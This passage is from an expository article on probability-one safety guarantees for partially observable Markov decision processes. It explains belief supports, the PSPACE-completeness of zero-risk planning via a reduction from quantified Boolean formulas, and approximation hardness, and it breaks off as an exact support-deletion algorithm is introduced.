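# Probability-one safety guarantees for partially observable Markov decision processes, and why they are scarce

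## What a probability-one guarantee says

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act on incomplete information about the state of its world. At each time step the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state partly by chance, and the agent receives an observation, which may identify the new state or reveal almost nothing about it. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, operations researchers developed it further, and artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it for planning. Applications include robot navigation, machine maintenance, aircraft collision avoidance and the management of patients with heart disease.

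The usual goal in a POMDP is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible on average. An agent following such a policy may still do something catastrophic. A probability-one safety guarantee is stricter, because it requires a policy under which the agent reaches certain forbidden states with probability exactly 0. Research on POMDPs has seldom aimed at this guarantee, for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Finding a policy that meets it can take too much computation. Researchers mostly chose another objective, so most of their tools are not designed to find such a policy. And in some models no such policy exists, because every policy carries some risk.

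A robot's safety can depend on what it knows as well as on where it stands. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with pits at 0 and 4, and must move one cell left or right at every step. If it knows which cell it is in, it can stay out of the pits forever by going right from cell 1, left from cell 3, and in either direction from cell 2. If it knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 3, it has no safe move, because going left is fatal from cell 1 and going right is fatal from cell 3.

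### The model and the policy

Formally, a POMDP is a tuple $(S, b_0, A, P, Z, O)$, where:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, which the agent does not see directly;
- $b_0$ is a probability distribution over $S$ for the starting state;
- $A$ is a finite set of actions;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $Z$ is a finite set of observations;
- $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability that the agent observes $z$ on arriving in $s'$.

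In the corridor, $S = \{0,1,2,3,4\}$ and $A = \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$. The moves are reliable, so for example $P(2 \mid 1, \text{right}) = 1$, and a robot that enters a pit stays there. The observations can vary between versions of the example. In the simplest version, the robot observes only whether it has fallen into a pit, so cells 1, 2 and 3 look the same.

Definitions differ slightly between papers. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, assign each state one fixed observation instead of a distribution over observations. This loses no generality, because a polynomial-size conversion turns one kind of model into the other. Most definitions also include a reward function, which is unnecessary here because rewards are irrelevant to computing which situations are safe, as Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) remark in *Compositional Shield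 Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*.

A policy $\pi$ maps the history so far, $h_t = (a_0, z_1, a_1, z_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, z_t)$, to the next action $a_t$. The history does not include the hidden states, so if two runs have produced the same actions and observations, the policy has to choose the same action in both, even if they have ended in different states. The robot that may be in cell 1 or cell 3 faces a difficulty only because of this restriction. Tossing a coin between left and right would not help it. More generally, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) note in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that deterministic policies are as powerful as randomised ones in a POMDP.

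### Belief and belief support

Histories grow without limit, so it is convenient to compress them. The belief $b$ is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum is the probability that the agent is in $s'$, calculated before it observes $z$. This is multiplied by $O(z \mid s')$, the probability of observing $z$ in $s'$, and the denominator rescales the results so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

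Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe an agent in a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It can move left or right, stays put if it hits a wall, and can tell only whether it is at the goal, cell 2. Suppose it is equally likely to be in cell 0, 1 or 3, so its belief is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13)$. It moves right and does not see the goal. It cannot have started in cell 1, since it would then have reached the goal. It is therefore in cell 1, having come from cell 0, or in cell 3, having hit the wall, and its belief is $(0, \tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$. If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, it must be in cell 3.

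The belief support $B$ is what remains of the belief after one throws the numbers away: the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. In the four-cell example the supports are $\{0,1,3\}$, then $\{1,3\}$, then $\{3\}$. The support has an update of its own, which Carr and colleagues write without any reference to Bayes' rule:

$$B' = \{\, s' \in S : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

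$B'$ holds the states that the agent can reach from the current support under action $a$ and that can produce observation $z$. The two updates agree on the support because the numerator in Bayes' rule is a product of non-negative terms, which is positive exactly when $s'$ meets both conditions.

The belief can change a great deal while its support stays the same. In the tiger problem, another example in the paper by Cassandra and colleagues, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one sound from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. More listening can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The support still contains both doors, because every sequence of sounds is possible whichever door the tiger is behind.

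### Two objectives

Let AVOID be the set of forbidden states. A policy has probability-one safety, which many papers call almost-sure safety, if

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{b_0}(\text{reach AVOID}) = 0.$$

The horizon is unlimited, so the probability covers all future steps. A reach-avoid objective adds a set REACH of goal states and the condition $\Pr^{\pi}_{b_0}(\text{reach REACH}) = 1$. In the corridor, staying out of the pits is a safety objective. If cell 2 held a charger, "get to the charger and never fall into a pit" would be a reach-avoid objective. Junges and colleagues call a policy winning from a belief if it meets the objective when started there, and they call the belief winning if such a policy exists.

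For both objectives only the support of the starting belief matters. Junges and colleagues state this as a lemma, and a short argument suffices to prove it. Fix a policy and let $E$ be the event that the objective fails. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{b}(E) = \sum_{s \in S} b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(E),$$

and a sum of non-negative terms is 0 only if every term is 0. So the policy is winning from $b$ exactly when it has no chance of failing from any single state in the support. The weights $b(s)$ drop out, and the same policy is winning from every other belief with the same support. A robot that is 99.9% sure of being in cell 1, with the remaining 0.1% on cell 3, is no better off than one with even odds, as far as this objective goes. It will almost certainly survive a move to the right, but "almost certainly" in that everyday sense is not enough.

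### "With probability 1" and "on every possible run"

In a finite model, a probability-one safety guarantee means that there is no possible run on which the robot falls into the pit. This is stronger than what probability 1 normally means, which falls short of certainty. For example, a dart that lands at a random point of a square misses the diagonal with probability 1, but it could still land there.

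Suppose that some possible run enters a forbidden state. It does so for the first time at some step $n$, and $n$ is finite, since the robot is either in the pit at a particular moment or has not fallen in yet. Consider the run up to that step, with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Under a deterministic policy its probability is

$$b_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, O(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}).$$

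Every factor is positive, because otherwise the run could not occur, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The product may be tiny. For example, twenty events in a row, each with a chance of one in a thousand, have a probability of $10^{-60}$. But the probability of failure is at least as large as the product, so it is also positive. The probability of failure is therefore exactly 0 only if no possible run fails, and the converse follows immediately.

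In the literature on games, the stronger property, that all possible runs meet the objective, is called sure winning. Chatterjee and Doyen state that sure and almost-sure winning coincide for safety but differ for reachability. Because they coincide for safety, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, can treat the POMDP as a game in which an opponent replaces chance and may pick any successor state that has positive probability. The agent can be safe with probability 1 in the POMDP exactly when it can beat that opponent. Much of the later work relies on this view.

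Reachability lacks the property, as repeated coin tosses show. If we toss a fair coin until it comes up heads, the chance of no heads in the first $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, which tends to 0, so heads comes up eventually with probability 1. An endless run of tails is still possible in the sense that each toss can come up tails. The earlier argument doesn't apply here because no finite stretch of tails amounts to failure, since the next toss may still be heads. Each finite stretch has positive probability, but the infinite run has probability 0, the limit of those probabilities. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives the example of a network that loses each message with probability $p$ and a sender that keeps sending the same message until it arrives. The first $k$ attempts all fail with probability $p^k$, which tends to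 0 as $k$ grows, so the message eventually arrives with probability 1, although no number of attempts makes delivery certain.

A reach-avoid guarantee therefore requires the agent to avoid the unsafe states on every possible run, but allows some runs to continue forever without reaching the goal, as long as those runs together have probability 0. This difference disappears with a finite horizon, meaning that the process ends after a fixed number of steps, because an event that depends on finitely many steps of a finite model has probability 1 only if it happens on every possible run. For example, the probability of getting heads within ten tosses of a fair coin is $1 - 2^{-10}$, since all ten tosses can land tails.

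Over an unlimited horizon, weaker forms of safety depend on the probability-one kind. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if a policy keeps the agent safe forever with any positive probability, then the agent has some chance of entering, while still safe, a state from which probability-one safety is available. If it could never enter such a state, it would fail with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ over every sufficiently long block of steps. Its chance of surviving $k$ blocks would then be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to 0. In the corridor, suppose a robot with even odds of being in cell 1 or cell 3 moves right. It falls with probability 1/2, and if it doesn't fall, it can conclude that it is in cell 2 and is safe from then on. Its 50% chance of surviving forever is therefore its chance of reaching a state where probability-one safety is available.

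### What the guarantee is relative to

A probability-one guarantee is about a model. It applies to a real robot only if the model is correct in the respects the guarantee depends on, which are fewer than one might expect.

The exact transition probabilities do not matter, only which ones are positive. For safety, this follows from the argument above, which used only the fact that each factor was positive. It also holds for whether a reach-avoid policy exists, because a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand still lands heads eventually. This relies on finiteness, since the coin might land tails forever if the chance of heads could shrink from toss to toss without a positive lower limit. Doyen and Guha therefore specify their stochastic games as graphs without transition probabilities. Carr and colleagues assume that the designer has only a partial model, in which the transition probabilities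 are unknown but positive. In one of their test environments, a grid, the agent moves one cell or, with probability 0.1, slips and moves two. Computing safety there requires only the fact that both moves are possible, not the probability of a slip.

A probability-one guarantee depends on which transitions the model includes. In the simplest corridor, the robot has no position readings. If it knows that it starts in cell 2 and every move works, it can alternate left and right forever, visiting cells 1 and 2 in turn, and its probability of reaching a pit is 0. Suppose now that the real robot's wheels spin one time in a thousand, leaving it where it was, and that the designer left this out of the model. The robot may move left to cell 1, fail to move right, and then move left into pit 0. This happens in the first three steps with probability $0.999 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about one in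 a thousand. If the robot survives, later slips keep shifting it one way or the other. A pit is always within reach of a few slips, so the one missing transition raises the probability of eventually reaching a pit from 0 to 1.

If the model includes the slip, this robot has no safe policy. After a first move left, it may be in cell 1 or 2. A second move left could then be fatal, while a move right would leave cells 1, 2 and 3 all possible, and from there a move in either direction could be fatal. The same argument holds in mirror image if the robot first moves right. Leaving a possible observation out of the model causes the same kind of error as leaving out the slip. If a sensor gives a reading that the model rules out for the robot's true cell, the support update removes that cell from the set of possibilities, and the robot plans as if it could not be there. The corridor example returns,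 with a faulty sensor of this kind, in the discussion of noisy perception.

A safety guarantee still holds if the model includes transitions that never occur in reality. Every real run is also a run of the model, so a policy that is safe on all runs of the model is safe in reality. However, the extra transitions may rule out policies that would have been safe. They can also invalidate the reachability guarantee in a reach-avoid objective. For example, a policy that waits for a door to open will wait forever if the door opens only in the model.

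Designers often have to estimate the list of possibilities from data, which changes the form of the guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) considers an agent whose perception model comes from a dataset. With probability at least $\lambda$ over the data, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are per-step safety levels. If $\beta\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.37 after 100 steps and below 0.0001 after 1,000, though the paper notes that the agent may do much better in practice. A probability-one guarantee does not weaken over time, and it has no $\lambda$ because it takes the list of possibilities as given.

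### How hard the question is: the complexity classes

Whether a probability-one policy exists is a yes-or-no question about a given model. Computer scientists classify such questions by how fast the worst-case time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "efficiently". NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Such an assignment may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. Most researchers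 believe that all four are different, but they have proved only that P differs from EXPTIME.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. Almost nobody expects to find a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem, and an EXPTIME-complete problem provably has none. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm halts with a correct answer on every input.

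The standard PSPACE-complete problem is the quantified Boolean formula: given a logical formula in which "for all" or "there exists" governs every variable, decide whether it is true. The order of the quantifiers is what gives the problem its bite. The formula

$$\forall x\, \exists y\; (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$$

is true, since whoever picks $y$ can look at $x$ and choose the opposite. Swap the quantifiers to get $\exists y\, \forall x$ and the formula is false, because now $y$ has to be fixed before $x$ is known. The robot that may be in cell 1 or cell 3 is in the same position. For every cell there is a safe move, but there is no move that is safe for every cell.

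Hidden state makes the safety question much harder. When the agent can see the state, deciding whether probability-one safety is achievable is P-complete. For POMDPs over an unlimited horizon, Chatterjee and colleagues list the same question as EXPTIME-complete. Lowering the required probability does not make such questions easier. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 over an unlimited horizon is also EXPTIME-complete, but with probability at least $\tfrac12$ the question is undecidable, as Chatterjee and Doyen recall. At a threshold of $\tfrac12$, the exact probabilities matter, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs to distinguish. At probability 1, only the supports of the beliefs matter, and a model with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports, which is 31 for the corridor.

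## The 1987 proof that planning for zero risk is PSPACE-complete

The standard reference for the hardness of POMDP planning is Theorem 6 of *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), which had circulated as a report in 1985. In its setting, an agent incurs costs over a fixed number of steps and tries to minimize the expected total cost. The theorem states that deciding whether some policy keeps this expected cost at or below a given number is PSPACE-complete. That number is zero in all the hard cases in the proof, so the problem is to decide whether the agent can be certain of incurring no cost, which is a question about probability-one safety.

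### From a formula to a process

To prove a problem PSPACE-hard, it is enough to translate a known PSPACE-complete problem into it in polynomial time without changing any answers. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis start from QSAT, the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. The formula has $n$ variables, each quantified by "there exists" (an existential variable) or "for all" (a universal variable), and $m$ clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins a few literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

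QSAT is easier to picture as a game. One player sets the existential variables, the other sets the universal ones, and they move in the order of the quantifiers. The formula is true exactly when the first player can always make every clause hold. In the translated process the agent takes the first player's part and chance takes the second's:

1. The process picks one of the $m$ clauses, each with probability $1/m$. The agent does not learn which.
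2. The process then goes through the variables in order. The agent chooses the value of each existential variable. A fair coin chooses the value of each universal variable, and the agent sees how it landed.
3. Throughout, the process keeps one bit, which records whether the values so far have made the picked clause true. The agent cannot see this bit.
4. After the last variable, the agent pays 1 if the picked clause is still not true, and otherwise pays nothing.

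Each variable takes two steps, one to set it and one to update the bit. With one step at the start for the pick and one at the end for the payment, the horizon is $2n+2$. (The article has $2m+2$ in one place, a slip that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in a one-line *Erratum*, put right.)

A state needs to record only the picked clause, the current variable and its value, and the bit, so there are roughly $6nm$ states, or about 24,000 for 40 variables and 100 clauses. A process that checked the whole formula at the end would need to store the values of all the variables, and 40 variables have $2^{40}$ possible assignments, or about $10^{12}$. Checking a single random clause avoids needing that many states, and the agent still has to prepare for every clause because it doesn't know which one the process will check.

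Later proofs reuse the idea of a secret spot check. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues construct a process that tests two agents on long strings of bits that each has seen. The process stores only one bit of each string, and the agents cannot know which one, so they have to answer truthfully about all of them.

### Two clauses in two orders

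The formula from the earlier example, now written as $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$, has two clauses, so the process picks each with probability $\tfrac12$.

Suppose the quantifiers are $\exists x_1 \forall x_2$. The agent must set $x_1$ before the coin decides $x_2$. If it sets $x_1$ to true, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Picked clause | Coin makes $x_2$ true | Coin makes $x_2$ false |
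|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \lor x_2$ | pays 0 | pays 0 |
| $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2$ | pays 1 | pays 0 |

The agent reaches the bad outcome with probability $\tfrac14$. If it sets $x_1$ to false, the bad outcome moves to the opposite corner of the table, where the process picks $x_1 \lor x_2$ and the coin makes $x_2$ false. Choosing $x_1$ at random only mixes these two cases. The best policy is therefore safe with probability $\tfrac34$, and no policy is safe with probability 1.

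If the order is reversed to $\forall x_2 \exists x_1$, the coin lands first, and the agent sees the result and sets $x_1$ to the opposite value. Both clauses then hold on every run, so the agent is safe with probability 1 whichever clause the process picked.

If the agent were told which clause was picked, it could also avoid every penalty in the first order, $\exists x_1 \forall x_2$. It would set $x_1$ to true for the clause $x_1 \lor x_2$ and to false for $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2$. The formula would still be false, because it requires a single value of $x_1$ that works for both clauses. The translation therefore works only if the agent cannot see which clause was picked.

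The agent never gains any information about which clause the process picked, because it sees only the values of the variables, and these come about in the same way whatever the pick. Each clause therefore keeps probability $1/m$, but the bit that goes with it can change. After the agent sets $x_1$ to true, for example, the belief support contains two states, one in which the picked clause is $x_1 \lor x_2$ and already holds, and one in which it is $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2$ and does not hold yet. The belief support thus records which clauses hold so far, and the agent is safe if every clause holds at the end. The number of possible supports at a given stage can grow exponentially with the number of clauses, up to $2^m$, even though the agent learns nothing about the pick.

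### Why zero cost means a true formula

The translation has to preserve the answer in both directions. Suppose first that the formula is true. Then there are rules for setting each existential variable from the values before it so that every clause holds. The agent has seen all the earlier values, so it can follow these rules. The picked clause then holds on every run, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

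For the other direction, suppose that some deterministic policy has expected cost 0. Cost is never negative, so every possible run has cost 0. Take any setting of the universal variables. The coins produce it with positive probability, and the process may have picked any of the $m$ clauses beforehand. The agent sees the same history in all $m$ cases, so it sets the existential variables in the same way. If the resulting assignment violated some clause, the run in which the process had picked that clause would have positive cost. That run is possible, so the assignment must satisfy every clause. This holds for every setting of the universal variables, so the policy amounts to a winning strategy in the QSAT game, and the formula is true.

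A fair coin can replace "for all" because a policy is safe with probability 1 only if it is safe on every possible run, including those where the coins land as an opponent would have chosen. Chatterjee and colleagues also replace an opponent with chance when they translate fully observable games into fully observable decision processes.

### A theorem about probability one

Because the agent pays either 0 or 1, its expected cost is simply the probability that it pays:

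$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{pays } 1) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{pays } 0) = \Pr(\text{pays } 1).$$

Deciding whether some policy has expected cost 0 is therefore the same as deciding whether some policy has probability 0 of reaching a forbidden state, meaning a final state in which the picked clause does not hold. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) restates the 1987 result in this form, as the problem of avoiding certain state-action pairs with probability 1.

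Summaries of the theorem usually mention only rewards, so this is easy to miss. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), for instance, correctly states that exact planning is PSPACE-hard. In the general problem, as Bernstein and colleagues define it, the input includes a threshold $K$ and the question is whether some policy earns at least $K$ in expectation. If costs count as negative rewards, the 1987 processes are instances with $K = 0$. An algorithm for every threshold would have to handle this one too, so the general problem is at least as hard. The proof shows that staying safe for certain is itself hard, but someone who knows only the summary could easily conclude that the difficulty lies in earning the last fraction of a reward, and that an agent which only wants to stay safe has a simpler task.

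Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss the similar-sounding but far easier question of whether any policy can earn more than 0 in expectation when rewards are never negative. This problem is complete for NL, the class inside P of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory. Answering it only requires finding a path from the starting state to a reward, because an agent that takes the actions along that path, without looking at its observations, has some chance of following it to the end. Hidden states do little harm here because one successful run is enough. A zero-cost policy, however, must avoid cost on every possible run, and the agent has to choose its actions without knowing which run it is on.

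### Why polynomial memory is enough

PSPACE-completeness also requires an algorithm that answers the question with a polynomial amount of memory. For zero cost, a recursion on belief supports does this. Write $B_{a,z}$ for the support that follows $B$ after action $a$ and observation $z$. With $t$ steps left, the agent can stay safe from $B$ under the following condition:

$$\text{Safe}(B,t) \iff B \cap \text{AVOID} = \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \bigl(t = 0 \ \text{ or } \ \exists a\, \forall z\; \text{Safe}(B_{a,z},\, t-1)\bigr),$$

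where $z$ runs over the observations that are possible after $a$. Written out in full, the condition says that there is a first action such that for every first observation there is a second action, and so on. This is the alternation that makes a quantified formula hard, so it is no accident that QSAT translates so neatly into POMDPs.

An algorithm can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, erasing each branch after exploring it. It then needs to store only the supports along the current branch, which take at most $(T+1)|S|$ bits for a horizon of $T$ steps, plus the action and observation it is trying at each level. The running time can still grow exponentially with $T$. With two actions, two observations and 20 steps, there are $4^{20}$ branches, or about $10^{12}$, though the algorithm never holds more than 21 supports at once.

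For a threshold other than zero, the algorithm must track probabilities instead of supports. It sums the costs over observations and takes the minimum over actions. Each step adds a limited number of digits to the numbers, so the memory stays polynomial.

All this assumes a limited horizon, which in the 1987 theorem is at most the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues make nearly the same assumption and remark that their upper bounds depend on it. Without such a limit, an input could specify a horizon of one million in seven digits, but the recursion would be a million levels deep.

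### How small the risk can be

If the formula is false, every policy carries some risk, but the risk can be extremely small. Let $k$ be the number of universal variables. For any policy, at least one setting of those variables leads to an assignment that breaks at least one clause. The coins produce this setting with probability $2^{-k}$, and the process has picked the broken clause with probability $1/m$. The two are independent, so

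$$\Pr(\text{pays } 1) \;\geq\; \frac{2^{-k}}{m} \;\geq\; \frac{2^{-n}}{m}.$$

Some formulas come down to the first of these bounds. Take forty universal variables $u_1, \dots, u_{40}$ and require at least one of them to be true. If clauses may have only three literals, one can spread this requirement over 38 clauses with the help of existential variables $y_1, \dots, y_{37}$ that the agent sets last:

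$$(u_1 \lor u_2 \lor y_1) \land (\lnot y_1 \lor u_3 \lor y_2) \land \dots \land (\lnot y_{37} \lor u_{39} \lor u_{40}).$$

If any $u_i$ is true, the agent can choose the $y$'s so that every clause holds. If all forty are false, the first clause forces $y_1$ to be true, the second then forces $y_2$ to be true, and so on until the last clause fails. The agent can do no better than to let one clause fail. Adding 62 clauses that the agent can always satisfy brings the total to 100. The best policy then pays with probability

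$$\frac{2^{-40}}{100} \approx 9 \times 10^{-15}.$$

An approximate planner could easily miss this. Even if it computes the lowest expected cost to within a billionth, it gives the same answer here as for a true formula, whose cost is exactly 0. Simulation would not help much either, because at a million runs per second, the first failure would take about three and a half years to appear on average. With 50 universal variables instead of 40, a computer that stores the probability of success in double precision would round it to exactly 1.

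One could ask an approximate planner for more accuracy, but accuracy has a price. Dobson and colleagues study models in which, whatever the hidden state, a decoder can guess it from the latest observation with probability at least $\rho$. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward, and the main factor in its running time is

$$\left(\frac{C_1 |A||Z||S|H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

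where $H$ is the horizon and the $C$'s are constants. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ this grows only a little faster than a polynomial. To separate zero from $2^{-k}/m$, however, $\varepsilon$ must be about that small. The base is then at least of order $2^k$ and the exponent at least of order $k$, so the bound on the running time grows like $2^{ck^2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. That is no better than trying every setting of the universal variables.

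For many purposes, an engineer can reasonably treat a risk of $9 \times 10^{-15}$ as zero. A fleet of machines could complete a billion runs with only about one chance in 100,000 of any failure. The sensible requirement is then a chance constraint, which requires only that the probability of failure stay below a chosen positive number.

The reply assumes that the universal variables are independent and fair, though. In the example, the agent fails only when all forty come out false. If each does so with probability 0.9, the risk rises from about $10^{-14}$ to about 0.00015, or one in 7,000. If a single fair coin decides all forty, the risk is one in 200. A policy for a true formula remains safe under all of these changes, because its guarantee depends only on which outcomes are possible. So the difference between a risk of zero and a risk of $10^{-14}$ can matter in practice, at least to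 a designer who doesn't fully trust the model's probabilities.

Approximating the best expected reward is also hard in general. Lusena and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it to within a fixed percentage only if P = PSPACE. They could not reuse the 1987 construction, because the expected rewards it produces for true and false formulas are too close together. They used a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir instead, which allows any problem in PSPACE to be translated into a game against chance that the first player can win either almost always or almost never. Even a rough approximation is enough to distinguish these two cases, so it would solve a PSPACE-complete problem. The engineer's question is less strict than the probability-one question, but it is also intractable in the worst case.

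### Unlimited preparation does not help

Corollary 1 of the 1987 article concerns doing a very long computation in advance so that the robot can then act quickly. The designer may compute for any length of time, but the result must fit in a file of polynomial size. The robot then has polynomial time and memory to choose each action, using the file and its observations so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, most likely, no such arrangement can carry out an optimal policy for every POMDP.

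"Most likely" stands for an assumption about complexity classes, and the zero-cost processes show where it comes in. Suppose that a suitable file existed for every process. Then a quantified formula would be true exactly when

$$\exists \text{ file} \;\; \forall \text{ runs}: \text{ the robot, using this file, pays nothing.}$$

The robot acts quickly, so checking a single run takes polynomial time. A formula with any number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all" would therefore shrink to a statement with one "there exists" followed by one "for all". Problems of this form make up a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which lies inside PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$ is strictly smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for some processes the file does not exist. This holds however long the preparation takes, because the argument does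 not depend on how the file is found.

The obvious ways to build such a robot can take too much space or too much time. One is to store the right action for every history in a table. Looking up an action is then fast, but if an existential variable comes after forty universal ones, the right choice may depend on all forty, and the table needs about $10^{12}$ entries for that variable alone. The other is to store only the model and work out each action on the spot, which takes little space but may take exponential time. The hard part is deciding what to do with a given score sheet of clauses. The score sheet itself, which keeps track of what has happened, takes only one bit per clause.

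Many policies do have short descriptions. In the small example, the safe policy for $\forall x_2 \exists x_1$ is to set $x_1$ to the opposite of $x_2$. A designer could consider only policies with short descriptions, which changes the complexity of the problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) shows that finding the best small policy is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, a class inside PSPACE. Roughly, one guesses a small policy and then evaluates it, and the evaluation is itself hard because it involves adding up the rewards over exponentially many runs. Evaluation is simpler for zero cost, since it only has to establish that no bad run exists. The drawback of this approach is that when no small policy is safe, a large one still might be.

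### With no observations at all

Corollary 2 concerns an agent that receives no observations. Its policy is a fixed list of actions, one for each step, and deciding whether such a list can achieve zero cost is NP-complete.

The problem is in NP because a list of actions is short and easy to check. Starting from the initial distribution, one computes the distribution over states after each action and adds up the expected costs. The problem is NP-hard by a reduction from satisfiability, which uses a formula whose variables are all existential. The process secretly picks a clause, and the agent sets the variables one after another, with no coin tosses to observe. The agent can guarantee zero cost exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

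Planning is easier when the agent observes nothing, although the agent does worse. In the small example, an agent that cannot see $x_2$ can do no better than $\tfrac34$, whichever variable comes first. But the designer only has to search through lists of actions, whereas a policy that uses observations is a tree that branches at each one and can be exponentially large. Planning is also easier when the agent sees the full state, because it can then ignore the past. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that this case is P-complete. The problem is hardest when the agent sees only part of the state, because its best action can then depend on its history.

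The gap between true and false formulas is much wider in this version. There are no coins, so if the formula is false the agent pays with probability at least $1/m$. Lusena and colleagues widen the gap further in a related construction by chaining $m^2$ copies of the process together and giving a reward only to an agent that gets through all of them. If the formula is true, the agent always succeeds. If it is false, the probability of success is at most

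$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \leq e^{-m},$$

which for 100 clauses is less than $10^{-43}$. Even a very crude estimate of the best expected reward would then reveal whether the formula is true. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko (1996), in *On the Complexity of Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, likewise show that without observations it is NP-hard to construct even a very weak approximation to the best policy. The same trick of chaining copies would not rescue the version with coin tosses. When the risk in a single copy is only $2^{-k}/m$, it takes on the order of $2^k m$ copies before failure becomes likely, and a process of that size is no longer a quick translation of the formula.

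### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Because the problem is PSPACE-complete, any algorithm that always gives the right answer takes more than polynomial time on some family of models as they grow, unless P = PSPACE. This does not show that any particular model is hard, or at what size models become hard. For example, the two-clause process is an instance of the PSPACE-complete problem, and a table with four entries was enough to solve it.

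Lusena and colleagues likewise say that their results rule out only a guarantee that algorithms will always be both fast and close to optimal. They expect existing algorithms to be both on many POMDPs. Dobson and colleagues add that people often solve NP-hard problems efficiently in practice, because real problems tend to have more structure than the worst case.

The 1987 processes look unlike most robots' problems. The agent never receives any information about the picked clause, whereas a robot normally carries sensors to find out where it is. One observation in the construction can cover $2m$ states, so no decoder can guess the state with probability above $1/(2m)$ in every case, and this limit falls towards zero as the formula grows. The agent's early choices also have to fit with coin tosses that may come much later.

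Models with a natural kind of uncertainty can be hard too. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, study an agent that sees its own state perfectly but does not know which of several environments it is in, such as a robot that doesn't know where a fixed obstacle stands. Deciding whether the agent can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, and remains PSPACE-hard when the model has no cycles. Their proof also starts from quantified formulas, and the unknown environment has much the same role as the secretly picked clause. They still built an algorithm for these models that outperformed general POMDP methods on their benchmarks, so one mostly has to find out whether a given model is tractable by trying to solve it.

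The theorem also does not establish whether a safe policy exists in a given model. The process for $\exists x_1 \forall x_2$ has none, and a faster computer would not change that. The agent would need different information, such as the value of $x_2$ before it chooses or a hint about which clause the process has picked.

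## The exact algorithm that tracks sets of possible states

The recursion $\text{Safe}(B,t)$ decides whether an agent can stay safe for $t$ more steps by counting down to the last one, but a robot that must stay out of the pits forever has no last step. Let $W_t$ be the collection of supports from which the robot can stay safe for $t$ steps. A robot that can stay safe for $t+1$ steps can also stay safe for $t$, so these collections never gain supports as $t$ grows. A finite model has finitely many supports, so the collections must eventually stop shrinking. The robot can stay safe forever from exactly the supports that remain.

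### Deleting supports

The algorithm computes these collections one after another:

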